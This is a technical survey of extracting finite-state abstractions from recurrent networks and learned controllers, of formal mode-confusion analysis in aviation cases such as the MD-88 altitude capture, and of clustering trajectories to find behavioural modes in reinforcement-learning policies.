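# Extracting finite-state abstractions from learned controllers and sequence models

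## What a finite-state abstraction of a learned system is

A finite-state abstraction of a learned system is a small state machine that stands in for a trained neural network. The network may keep its memory in hundreds of continuous numbers. The state machine has a short list of states and a table of rules for moving between them, so an engineer can read it and a program can search all of it.

Aviation shows why a finite-state abstraction is useful. A conventional autopilot has modes, such as altitude capture and altitude hold, which engineers named, programmed and described in the manual. Modes are mutually exclusive sets of behaviours, each with its own response to inputs, so the same turn of a knob can do different things in different modes. A neural network trained to fly the same aircraft may also behave in distinct regimes, perhaps one near the ground and another in a steep turn, but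 nobody has listed them and no variable in the code records which one is active. This makes it hard to apply safety methods that start from a list of modes. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes both the automation and the pilot's understanding of it as state machines, then uses a program to search for points where the two differ. These differences can reveal mode confusion, in which a pilot is mistaken about the current mode or what it does. Using this method on a neural network requires first producing a state machine that describes the network's behaviour.

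### A machine with four states

A finite-state machine, or automaton, consists of a finite list of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. In a Moore machine each state has a fixed output, while in a Mealy machine the output depends on both the state and the current input.

The running example here is a recognizer for strings of 0s and 1s. It must accept a string if 000 never occurs in it and reject it otherwise. The computer scientist Masaru Tomita included this language among seven that he used as test cases in 1982, and researchers still try out extraction methods on them, as in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025). Four states are enough:

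| State | What the machine has read so far | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | nothing yet, or the last symbol was 1 | accept | B | A |
| B | exactly one 0 at the end | accept | C | A |
| C | exactly two 0s at the end | accept | D | A |
| D | 000 has occurred somewhere | reject | D | D |

The string 10010 takes the machine through A, B, C, A and B, so the machine accepts it. The string 1000 ends in D, so the machine rejects it. This is a Moore machine because each state determines the verdict. A Mealy version would put "reject" on the arrow from C to D and on the two arrows that loop at D.

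The machine needs four states because strings fall into four groups, where two strings belong to the same group if they get the same verdict whatever follows them. The strings 0 and 110 belong to the same group and can share a state. The strings 0 and 00 cannot, because after one more 0 the first is still acceptable and the second is not. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, sets out the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which shows that these groups are exactly the states of the smallest machine for a language. States and modes need not match one to one. An operator watching this machine would arguably care about only two modes, "still acceptable" and "permanently rejected", and the first covers three states.

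### The same machine inside a network

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The update has the form

h_next = g(h, x)

where h is the current hidden state, x is the new input and g is a function whose details come from training. A second function turns the hidden state into an output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes the hidden state as a compressed memory of all past inputs. The format is the same as the automaton's: a start state, a transition rule and an output rule. Marzouk gives a single definition that covers both, and the only difference lies in whether the state comes from a finite list or from a space of real vectors.

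Strictly speaking, even that difference disappears on a real computer. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network with D hidden units, each stored in k bits, is already a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. Ten units at 32 bits each give about 2 × 10^96 states, so an abstraction has to make the automaton small.

It does this with an abstraction function, which assigns every hidden vector to one of a few states. For example, a memory might hold a single number h, which starts at 0. An input of 0 adds 0.25 to h, up to a maximum of 1. An input of 1 divides h by 4 if h is below 0.75, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The system accepts a string if h is below 0.75 at the end. This rule recognizes exactly the strings without 000, yet it has no list of states. After the strings 0, 010 and 01010, h is 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.328125,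 and each further 10 added to the string brings h closer to one third without ever repeating a value.

Now cut the range into four intervals:

- h below 0.25 is state A;
- h from 0.25 up to 0.5 is state B;
- h from 0.5 up to 0.75 is state C;
- h of 0.75 or more is state D.

All the values that were approaching one third fall in B, and any two values in the same interval move to the same interval on the same input. If α is the abstraction function and T is the transition table, then α(g(h, x)) = T(α(h), x) for every h and x. This means that updating the memory and then looking up its state gives the same result as looking up the state and then using the table. When this equation holds, and the start state and outputs also match, the four-state machine describes the system exactly.

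People have also found the four states in trained networks, which don't have such convenient intervals. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, trained a network with ten hidden units on this language, and it classified all 100 of their test strings correctly. They then restricted its memory to a coarse code. The memory took 17 or 18 distinct values, depending on the size of the code, and merging the values that gave the same outputs whatever input followed left four states with no loss of accuracy.

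Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, offer some evidence of how such states form. They trained a network with 100 hidden units to report whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, using only strings of up to ten symbols. At intervals during training, they extracted a machine by treating each distinct hidden vector as a state. At first the machine grew into a tree, with a separate state for every training string. Around the time the training error reached zero, the states began to merge, until the machine was finite and the network also classified far longer strings correctly, up to the 10,000 symbols they tested. They checked all 103,460 pairs of vectors that had merged, and each pair agreed on every possible later output. Parity is a very simple task, and an aircraft controller may not contain such a simple machine.

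### Controllers and the closed loop

In a controller, the network computes a policy, which is a function that chooses an action from what the controller observes. A recurrent policy chooses each action from its hidden state, then updates that state using the next observation. A natural abstraction of it is therefore a Moore machine with an action attached to each state.

Unlike a string recognizer, a controller affects its own later inputs, because its action moves the aircraft and the aircraft's motion determines the next observation. Controller and aircraft together form a closed loop. (A policy can also run open-loop, without using its observations. Koul and colleagues found one for the Atari game Freeway that pressed Up at every step.) The policy's table on its own includes transitions for inputs that the aircraft might never produce. Suppose the string source in the running example could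 never send two 0s in a row. State D would still be in the table, but the recognizer would never reach it. Which states can occur depends on the whole loop, and requirements usually concern the loop as well. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the typical requirement that whenever some variable reaches a critical threshold, it falls back below it soon afterwards.

### Searching every state

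Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a finite model for violations of a stated property. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) list its parts: a formal language for the property, an encoding of the system as a state machine, and an exhaustive search procedure. If the property fails, most tools return a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in the violation.

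To check the property "once the recognizer has rejected, it never accepts again", the search starts at A, finds B, then C, then D, and stops because both arrows from D lead back to D. It has looked at only four states and eight transitions, but its answer covers strings of every length, which no amount of testing could do. Listing states one by one becomes impractical for large systems, and Clarke and colleagues put the comfortable limit at around a million states. Cleverer encodings have handled more than 10^120, but they exploited regularities in circuits and protocols that a matrix of trained weights need not have. They may therefore fail on the ten-unit network above, even though 10^120 seems large enough to cover it.

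### One transition too many, one too few

The intervals in the toy example were exact because they were chosen with the answer in mind. An extracted machine usually has errors, and its uses depend on the direction of those errors.

If we add one transition to the table, so that in state B the input 0 may lead either to C or back to B, the machine becomes an over-approximation, which allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly others. A search of this machine shows that a string with fewer than three 0s can never be rejected, since every route to D still uses at least three 0s. This must also hold for the real system, because the search covered all of its runs. When we check whether a string containing 000 can ever be accepted, the search finds a violation, the run A, B, B, B. This is a spurious counterexample because the real system cannot produce it, but we have to replay the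 run on the real system to find that out.

Badly placed boundaries produce this kind of extra transition. Suppose we move the boundary between A and B in the toy memory from 0.25 down to 0.1. After the string 001 the memory holds 0.125, which now counts as B, and the next 0 takes it to 0.375, which is also B. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, gives a smaller example, a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If we merge green and yellow into a single state "go", then "go" leads to itself, because green leads to yellow. The abstract light can then stay on "go" forever, although the real one always returns to red. The paper's remedy is to split the state that causes the extra transition and search again.

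If we instead delete the transition from C to D in the original table, we get an under-approximation, which allows only behaviours the real system has and may miss some. If a search finds that this machine can accept 1001, the real system can too. But the search will also wrongly find that the recognizer can never reject a string, because the deleted transition was the only way into D. Anyone who built the machine by watching a network read only strings without 000 would end up with this table.

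Proving that something never happens, such as an autopilot changing mode without telling the pilot, requires an over-approximation. An under-approximation can show that something does happen, which may be more useful for finding bugs. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* explores only behaviour the program can produce, so the errors it finds are real.

Most extraction recipes guarantee neither. Grouping hidden vectors tends to add behaviour, as the shifted boundary did. Marzouk reports that when one group then leads to two different groups on the same input, the common practice is to keep only the more frequent transition. This discards real behaviour. The resulting abstraction can have extra transitions in some places and be missing real ones in others.

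People usually judge an extracted machine by its fidelity, the rate at which it agrees with the network on some set of inputs. Faithfulness, the extent to which conclusions drawn from the machine also hold of the network, is harder to judge, and an old experiment shows how much the two can differ. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn trained five small networks to recognize binary strings that don't contain 000, using about a tenth of the 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols. One network made no errors on any string of up to fifteen symbols, and they extracted the correct four-state machine from it. Another classified 99.85% of the strings of up to ten symbols correctly, but its mistakes included accepting 000 and 1000. As a model of this second network, the four-state machine would have 99.85% fidelity on those strings, yet it would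 wrongly imply that the network never accepts a string containing 000, which is the property it was meant to establish.

Some errors also appear only on long strings. For the language that consists only of 1s, Watrous and Kuhn extracted a correct machine from a network that had passed every test on strings of up to fifteen symbols. The same network failed on a string of a hundred 1s; its memory began to oscillate after about the thirtieth.

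### Where to look for the states

The hidden state is the obvious place to look for the abstraction's states. The method is to run the network, record its hidden vectors, group them into states, and note which state follows which. This requires access to the network's internals and assumes that vectors with the same meaning lie close together.

Another method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. To compare the strings 0 and 110, for example, we feed each to the network followed by many different continuations. If the outputs always match, we treat the two strings as one state, and if any continuation gives different outputs, we treat them as two. This applies the test for the smallest machine experimentally, but we can try only finitely many continuations.

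The third place is the network's own formula, for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. While the same units stay on, such a network is a single linear formula, and the set of inputs for which this is so is an activation region. Bollig gives a network with three ReLU units that computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

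Ignoring the boundaries, where an input to a unit is exactly zero, there are four activation regions, depending on whether x₁ exceeds x₂ and whether x₂ is positive. The output is x₁ in two of the regions and x₂ in the other two, so counting each region as a mode would give twice as many modes as the behaviour warrants.

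## How formal mode-confusion analysis works and what it needs from a model

Pilots get confused about modes often enough to justify comparing a state machine of the automation with one of the pilot's understanding of it. Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, cite a survey of 1,268 pilots that the Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation published in 1999. Of those who responded, 73% had accidentally selected a wrong mode at some point, and 61% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. They also cite an MIT study that found 184 incidents involving mode awareness in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The survey figures don't show how many of these slips were dangerous, and pilots probably noticed most of them quickly.

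### The MD-88 altitude capture

Rushby explains the method using an incident in a flight simulator. NASA had asked 22 airline crews to fly realistic two-hour missions, and one crew climbed past its assigned altitude.

On this aircraft, the "pitch mode" determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a set rate, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant, and in altitude hold it stays level. The pilot can also arm altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop climbing at a selected altitude. If capture isn't armed, a climb continues past that altitude. Close to the selected altitude, the autopilot automatically enters a fourth pitch mode, here called levelling-off mode, in which the aircraft follows a smooth curve to that altitude. Entering this mode disarms capture.

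The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet, and air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed capture, and started climbing at about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered levelling-off mode and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel up to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with nothing armed to stop the climb. The only sign of this was that the word ALT had disappeared from one window of the mode display. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain remarked as they went through the altitude. He pressed altitude hold, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

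Rushby's model of the autopilot has two variables, the pitch mode (four values) and whether capture is armed (yes or no). It leaves out speeds, climb rates and the actual altitude. The pilot's mental model has a single yes-or-no variable, which records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. These are the rules for both:

| Event | Change in the autopilot | Change in the pilot's expectation |
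|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | Pitch mode becomes the one selected | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture arms if it was disarmed, and disarms if it was armed | Switches between yes and no |
| Aircraft comes near the selected altitude | If capture is armed, pitch mode becomes levelling-off and capture disarms | None |
| Aircraft reaches the selected altitude | If capture is armed or pitch mode is levelling-off, pitch mode becomes altitude hold and capture disarms | Becomes no |

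The pilot's model leaves out levelling-off mode altogether. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a useful mental model omits details that the pilot doesn't need. What matters is whether the pilot's expectation is still right, and Rushby states this as an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state:

pilot expects capture = (capture is armed OR pitch mode is levelling-off)

A program called Murφ (pronounced "Murphy") then applies the rules in every possible order and checks the invariant after each step. It took 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time to find this violation:

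| Step | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects capture | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Holds |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | Levelling-off | No | Yes | Holds |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | Fails |

This is a simplified version of the simulator incident. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already analysed it by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft enters altitude hold. Rushby added their repair to the model and ran the search again, which exposed another surprise. If the pilot arms capture and then selects altitude hold, the repaired autopilot disarms capture while the pilot still expects it. Leveson and Palmer's specification had the same problem, but they hadn't reported it.

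Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold suspends capture without cancelling it. The next search found that if a pilot presses the capture button again during levelling-off to cancel the capture, the capture is disarmed but the aircraft keeps flying the levelling-off curve. He then made the system ignore the button in levelling-off mode, and the final search found no errors. It covered 7 states and fired 41 rules in 0.23 seconds. Counting the three mode selections separately gives six rules, which would make 42 firings across the seven states, but the blocked button removes one.

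The last repair, however, blocks the button in both machines, so the pilot must also know that pressing it during levelling-off does nothing. That requires keeping track of levelling-off mode, which the one-variable model was meant to leave out. Rushby says that the best solution isn't obvious and that he chose this one for simplicity. He also doesn't claim that his rules match the real MD-88.

He then models a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that can flip the pilot's expectation at any moment, and the search finds many errors. As a remedy, he tests a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, with a pilot who looks at it before every action. With this change, the two machines agree after every pilot action.

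The same method works with an expectation simpler than a full mental model. Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, studied a surprise that had occurred several times on Airbus A320s in airline service. If the aircraft went too fast during a vertical-speed descent, its speed protection switched to a mode that gave priority to airspeed and headed for the altitude selected on the control panel. Late in an approach, the pilots may already have selected the altitude for a go-around, which can be above the aircraft. Extending the flaps too early lowers the speed limit, so it could trigger the protection and make a descending aircraft climb. A model with six variables and about ten rules was enough to find this problem when checked against the expectation that a descending aircraft never switches to a climb mode. An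 alternative design, which stays in the same mode and reduces the rate of descent, passed the same check.

In both cases the analysts knew the answer before they started. The problems in the repaired MD-88 design are better evidence for the method, because no one had reported them before the search found them.

### The flight guidance study

Joshi and colleagues analyzed a larger system, the mode logic of a representative flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's position, speed and altitude with the desired values and issues pitch and roll commands. They used both a model checker and a theorem prover (a program that helps its user construct a logical proof), mainly for exploration, in which an engineer states a property that is probably false and learns from the ways it fails. Verification instead uses the tool to confirm a property believed to be true.

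Their main example is ROLL mode. Pilots never select this mode directly. It is the default when another mode disengages, so there are many ways into it. The team started with 19 known ways and checked whether each one led to ROLL. They often found exceptions. For example, pressing a certain switch while the mode display was off led to ROLL unless someone pressed the heading switch at the same moment. Then they tried to prove that nothing else led to ROLL. The proof failed in places that revealed two more ways, making 21. Neither was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had been unable to write a complete list without the tools.

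Joshi and colleagues call a mode operationally relevant if being in it changes how the system reacts to the pilot or to its sensors. A hidden mode is an operationally relevant mode that the display doesn't show. To find hidden modes, the team identified all the factors that determine how each operator input affects each part of the system's state, then checked whether the pilot can see all of them.

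For example, the flight director is a set of guidance cues on the pilot's display, and each pilot has one. If the mode labels are showing and the pilot presses the flight director switch, the labels stay on in any of these cases:

- the pilot's own flight director was off;
- the aircraft is flying too fast;
- the autopilot is engaged;
- the other pilot's flight director is on.

The effect of one cockpit switch depends on four conditions. The pilot's own display or an alarm reveals the first three, but the fourth is visible only on the other pilot's display. The switch can therefore have different effects in situations that look identical to the pilot. Joshi and colleagues think this particular hidden mode is probably harmless. The same analysis also finds ignored commands, which are operator inputs that produce no visible change.

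They also proved a theorem about the displays. For any two states s₁ and s₂ in which this side of the duplicated system is active,

modes(s₁) ≠ modes(s₂) ⇒ display(s₁) ≠ display(s₂)

The proof that different modes always have different displays needed a theorem prover, because the model checker's branching-time logic can't express a comparison between two arbitrary states.

This theorem holds despite the hidden mode they had just found, because its definition of "modes" includes the pilot's own flight director but omits the other pilot's. The theorem covers only the modes in that definition, while the input-by-input test can find modes the definition omits.

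### What counts as a mismatch

Rushby's invariant requires the pilot to expect capture exactly when the autopilot is set to perform it. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, give a more rigorous definition of mode confusion, and it turns out to demand less than a perfect match. It uses two notions from the theory of communicating processes. A trace is a sequence of events, and a failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform next. If S is the behaviour the user expects and P is the system's behaviour as the user perceives it, there is no mode confusion when

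traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)

The condition on traces means that the system never does anything the user thought impossible, and the condition on failures means that it never fails to do something the user was counting on. A caller who knows that dialling a number leads to either a ringing tone or a busy tone would be surprised by silence, but not by either tone. A line that is always busy therefore meets both conditions. It would count as a confusion if the system had to match the caller's model exactly, because that model includes a ringing tone that never comes.

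Before comparing the two behaviours, Bredereke and Lankenau remove everything irrelevant to safety and pass both through a model of the user's senses. They define a mode as a potential future behaviour, so two states are different modes only if the system might later behave differently in a way that affects safety. This is the same test that put the strings 0 and 110 into one state of the four-state recognizer, applied here after the simplification.

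They tried the definition on a robotic wheelchair that shares control with its user and steers around obstacles. One of them, an experienced user, supplied the mental model. Describing what he could sense immediately exposed a problem. In a curve, the back of the chair swings out towards obstacles the user can't see, and the chair then brakes or swerves for no apparent reason. An automated search of around 100,000 states found two more confusions that were new to them. In one, the user believed the chair couldn't turn its wheels while standing still. It can, and starting with the wheels already turned may determine whether it gets past an obstacle. After they corrected these problems, the search proved there were no others, but only for that user's mental model.

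Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann check whether the interface gives the user enough information to follow the machine. Bredereke and Lankenau describe the method as combining the machine and the user's model into one state machine and searching it for three kinds of state. In an "error" state, the machine and the user's model are in different modes. In a "blocking" state, the machine can make a change that is missing from the user's model, and in an "augmenting" state, the user's model includes a change that the machine won't make. Degani and Heymann also have an algorithm that generates an interface and the matching information for the manual. Their approach requires the machine to be deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always lead to the same next state.

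### Nobody can read a mental model off a pilot

All these comparisons need a description of what the operator believes, and *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still lists getting an accurate one as a challenge. As Bredereke and Lankenau point out, people keep learning and forgetting, and during a task they use only the knowledge that seems relevant. Experts also disagree about what a pilot ought to know. Crow and colleagues report a study in which seven Airbus instructors and test pilots rated how important it was for pilots to know the conditions involved in 268 possible mode transitions on the A340. The ratings were close for some transitions and far apart for others.

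Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, replies that the analysis doesn't need any particular pilot's mental model, because its aim is to find error-prone designs. He argues that most reported surprises come from automation so badly designed that no plausible mental model could describe it accurately. A generic model will expose such a design. Analysts can build one from the displays, the manual and the assumption that the rules are fairly simple and regular. They can then simplify it as experience seems to simplify real mental models, by dropping rare transitions and merging similar rules. If the simplified model no longer predicts what the automation does, the designers should change the automation.

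This answer works well when the search finds a problem. A mental model with one variable was enough to reproduce the MD-88 incident, and it hardly matters whether any pilot held exactly that model. The answer is weaker when the search finds nothing, because the result covers only pilots whose thinking matches the model. Rushby also acknowledges that the method can't detect problems caused by overloaded attention or by difficulty recalling the right mental model.

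An analysis can also look for design flaws without using a mental model. Byrnes and Sturton did this in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness* for the 2018 international standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance behind the car in front. They wrote four properties, each of which rules out one known kind of design flaw. One is close to a formal version of the hidden-mode test. If two copies of the system are in the same mode, show the driver the same values, and receive the same inputs from the driver and the road, both must move to the same next mode. If they don't, the next mode depends on something the driver can't see.

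The search found 116 violations of the four properties. Byrnes and Sturton then modelled eight driving scenarios to see whether a driver who acts on the wrong mode, and corrects the mistake after a delay, could crash where an unconfused driver would not. They judged 62 of the violations potentially dangerous. The total of 116 is not a count of defects, because one of the properties forbids any mode change without a driver action, and Joshi and colleagues note that automation can't avoid such changes without losing its benefits.

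In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues studied the two fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019 by formally modelling part of the system that trims the aircraft's nose up or down. Pulling back on the control column stops nose-down trim if it comes from the autopilot, but not if it comes from MCAS, a flight control function added to the MAX. A pilot who can't tell which of them is acting can't predict whether pulling back will stop the trim, even though the system is completely predictable to its designer. The crew of the first aircraft to crash didn't know that MCAS existed. Because Barshi and colleagues did this work after the accidents, it shows that a small model can express the flaw, but not that anyone would have chosen to model that part of the aircraft beforehand.

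### What the technique demands of a system model

For these analyses, the model of the automation must meet five requirements, whether engineers wrote it from a specification or extracted it from a neural network.

1. It must define a response to every operator input in every state. The hidden-mode test goes through the inputs one at a time, and the search for ignored commands relies on the difference between a button that does nothing and a button whose effect nobody recorded.

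2. It must have no missing transitions if the analysis is to show that surprises are absent. If Rushby had left out everything the pilot can do during levelling-off, the original MD-88 design would have passed. Extra transitions do less harm. His model allows the aircraft to reach an altitude before coming near it, which might cause a false alarm but can't hide a real violation of the invariant. He warns that this reasoning fails for claims that something will eventually happen.

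3. Its states must mean something to an operator. Rushby could write his invariant because "capture is armed" and "pitch mode is levelling-off" both bear on whether the aircraft will stop climbing. If the states had only numbers, someone would first have to work out which numbers meant that.

4. It must link each state to what the operator sees. Without this link, there is no way to tell a hidden mode from a displayed one, or to test whether an indicator light would help a forgetful pilot.

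5. Its traces must be replayable on the real system. Replaying a trace is the way to rule out a spurious counterexample, and it is possible when the trace consists of events that someone can reproduce, such as pressing the capture button, approaching the selected altitude and then selecting vertical speed.

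## Finding behavioural modes by clustering trajectories

Mode-confusion analysis starts from a list of modes, but a trained network doesn't come with one. An easy way to propose a list is to record the network's behaviour and have a program group similar segments of the recordings, which requires no manual labelling. Each group, or cluster, is a candidate mode.

### From recordings to a transition table

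Suppose we have recorded a neural network flying an aircraft, with one set of measurements per second. Such a record is a trajectory, and getting modes out of it takes five steps:

1. Cut the trajectory into pieces. A sliding window of w measurements, moved along one measurement at a time, turns m measurements into m − w + 1 overlapping pieces.
2. Choose the features that describe each piece. These can be the aircraft's states, the network's actions or its hidden vectors.
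3. Define a distance between pieces, such as the straight-line distance between their lists of features.
4. Cluster the pieces. A common method, k-means, starts with k centres placed at random. It assigns every piece to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pieces, and repeats this until the assignments stop changing.
5. Estimate the transitions. The estimated probability of moving from cluster i to cluster j is the number of moves from i to j divided by the number of all moves out of i.

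If ten consecutive pieces are labelled "climb" four times, "level-off" twice and "hold" four times, in that order, then three of the four moves out of "climb" lead back to "climb", so its estimated probability of continuing is 0.75. The resulting table isn't yet a finite-state machine, because it doesn't show which inputs cause the moves. To build one, the analyst also has to record the pilot's inputs and count the transitions separately for each input. Many combinations of cluster and input will have few examples, and behaviour that never occurred during recording will have no cluster.

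Cutting a trajectory into sliding windows can produce misleading clusters. Keogh and Lin reported in 2005 that k-means on such windows often gives very different cluster centres from one random start to the next. Alexeev, Luo and colleagues explain some of the ways the method fails in *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows* (2025). They took 10,590 daily closing prices of Apple shares on a logarithmic scale, cut them into 100-day windows and grouped the windows into ten clusters. Every centre was almost a flat line, so the clusters only separated high prices from low ones. The same analysis of a flight might group the windows by altitude instead of by manoeuvre.

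Long windows fail in a different way, because clustering can group them by time instead of behaviour. For a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, the expected squared distance between windows starting at times s and s′ is w|s − s′|. Windows that are closer in time are therefore expected to be more similar, and Alexeev and colleagues prove that the clusters with the lowest expected cost are equal stretches of time. Clustering a flight this way could divide it into a beginning, middle and end, which an analyst might well mistake for climb, cruise and descent.

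The choice of features matters just as much. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) studied a network trained on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough energy to leave it. The aim was to group whole stretches of behaviour, whereas other methods group single hidden vectors to build a state machine, or apply k-means to transformer activations. Remman and Lekkas ran the network from 100 starting points, recorded the 64 numbers in its second-to-last layer, and cut each path where it changed rapidly. Clustering these pieces gave 17 clusters, one of which mixed at least three behaviours: accelerating right while moving right, accelerating left while moving right, and accelerating left while moving left. When they first compressed the 64 numbers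 to 13, the same recordings gave 42 clusters.

### Comparing runs of different speeds

Straight-line distance compares the first measurement with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Two identical manoeuvres look different if one starts a few seconds late. Dynamic time warping avoids this by letting either sequence pause while the other advances. For sequences x and y, it fills in a table

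D(i, j) = d(x_i, y_j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

where d is the distance between two single measurements and D(i, j) is the cheapest way to match the first i measurements of x with the first j of y. The sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 have distance zero. That is helpful if timing is irrelevant, but if altitude is the only feature, a gentle climb and a steep one will look nearly alike.

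Hierarchical clustering can use these distances without a preset number of clusters. It starts with every run in its own cluster and keeps merging the two closest clusters until one remains. The analyst then picks a distance threshold and undoes all merges above it.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, used this method on five simulated control tasks. They weren't clustering crashes. They had trained a rival agent for each task, searched for starting positions from which the rival scored higher, and then grouped the original agent's runs from those positions. These are the average numbers of clusters, with the threshold given as a fraction of the largest merge distance:

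| Threshold | CartPole | MountainCar | Acrobot | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 4 | 279 | 1,030 | 1,506 |
| 0.20 | 25 | 3 | 131 | 94 | 1,111 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 3 | 55 | 57 | 445 |

The search had found an average of about 106 such starting positions for CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and 1,543 for Walker2D (a two-legged walking robot). At the lowest threshold, then, nearly every run was its own pattern. Even at the highest threshold, Walker2D had hundreds of patterns, far too many for an operator to learn as a list of modes. He et al. attribute the differences between tasks partly to how many variables each has. MountainCar is the encouraging case, because thousands of runs fell into three or four groups at every threshold.

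### Clustering a graph of behaviours

Another approach first reduces behaviour to a moderate number of small units, then groups the units that belong together. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to read sequences of states and actions and predict the states that follow. At each step, the network has to replace its internal vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, so every step of a run gets one of 16 or 128 codes. The codes become the nodes of a graph, and the link from code i to code j has the weight

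w_ij = Count(i→j) + λ‖c_i − c_j‖²

where Count is the normalized frequency of that transition, c_i and c_j are the vectors for the two codes, and λ sets the balance between the terms. The purpose of the second term is to group similar codes. As printed, however, it grows with distance and would tie dissimilar codes together. A term that shrinks with distance, such as λ exp(−‖c_i − c_j‖²), would match the stated purpose.

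Spectral clustering then looks for groups of nodes with strong links inside and weak links between them. It adds the weights in both directions, S_ij = w_ij + w_ji, and forms the matrix L = D − S, where D is a diagonal matrix containing each node's total link weight. If the graph consists of k separate parts, exactly k eigenvalues of L are zero. If weak links join the parts, those eigenvalues stay small, and a gap separates them from the rest. For example, four codes in a row with link weights 1, 0.1 and 1 give eigenvalues of 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, and the gap after the second indicates two clusters. The method assigns nodes to clusters by running k-means on their entries in the eigenvectors for the k smallest eigenvalues.

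Rishav and colleagues applied this to recordings of partly trained agents in three environments. They got 12 clusters for a MiniGrid maze with lava and two goals, 10 for the Atari submarine game Seaquest, and 10 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Some clusters have clear descriptions, such as crossing lava or refilling oxygen. But three of the Seaquest clusters are labelled as varieties of exploration, and two of the MiniGrid clusters are both called "transition stage". MiniGrid had only 16 codes before clustering, so grouping them into 12 clusters merged very little.

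The analyst still influences the number of clusters when it is chosen by the eigenvalue gap, because the gap depends on λ. Rishav and colleagues tuned λ separately for each environment so that people could interpret the clusters, and settled on 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6. This is reasonable for producing explanations, but it makes the cluster counts weaker evidence that the network itself has 12 or 10 modes.

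### Models in which modes persist

The methods so far cluster first and count transitions afterwards. A hidden Markov model does both at once. It assumes that the system is in one of k modes at each step, that the next mode depends only on the current one, and that each mode produces its own distribution of measurements. ("Hidden" here means that the analyst can't observe the mode directly. It has nothing to do with what the cockpit displays.) The probability of modes z₁, …, z_T together with measurements x₁, …, x_T is

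P(z₁) P(x₁ | z₁) × ∏ P(z_t | z_{t−1}) P(x_t | z_t), with t running from 2 to T

If a mode continues with probability p at each step, it lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average, or 50 steps when p is 0.98. A high p helps prevent brief, spurious switches. If two modes both have p = 0.98, the probability of staying in the same mode for two steps is 0.98², while the probability of switching and then immediately switching back is 0.02². A single odd measurement would therefore have to be 2,401 times as likely under the other mode to justify a switch.

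A switching linear model also gives each mode its own rule of motion:

x_{t+1} = F_z x_t + G_z u_t + noise

Here x is the state of the aircraft, u is the pilot's input, and the matrices F and G depend on the mode z. This is closer to what an operator means by a mode, because G describes how the system responds to an input. In both models the analyst has to choose the number of modes, often by comparing how well models with different numbers of modes predict recordings held back from the fitting.

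In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to forage and survive in a grid world with food, water and predators. They clustered the agent's movement by its step size and turning angle over a moving window of seven steps, which gave three states: short-range, mid-range and long-range movement. The short-range state was common near food, and the mid-range state often coincided with predators. In a separate step, they fitted decision trees to predict changes of state. The important variables included the agent's food level, the presence of predators, the number of cows nearby, and how uncertain the agent was of its own position.

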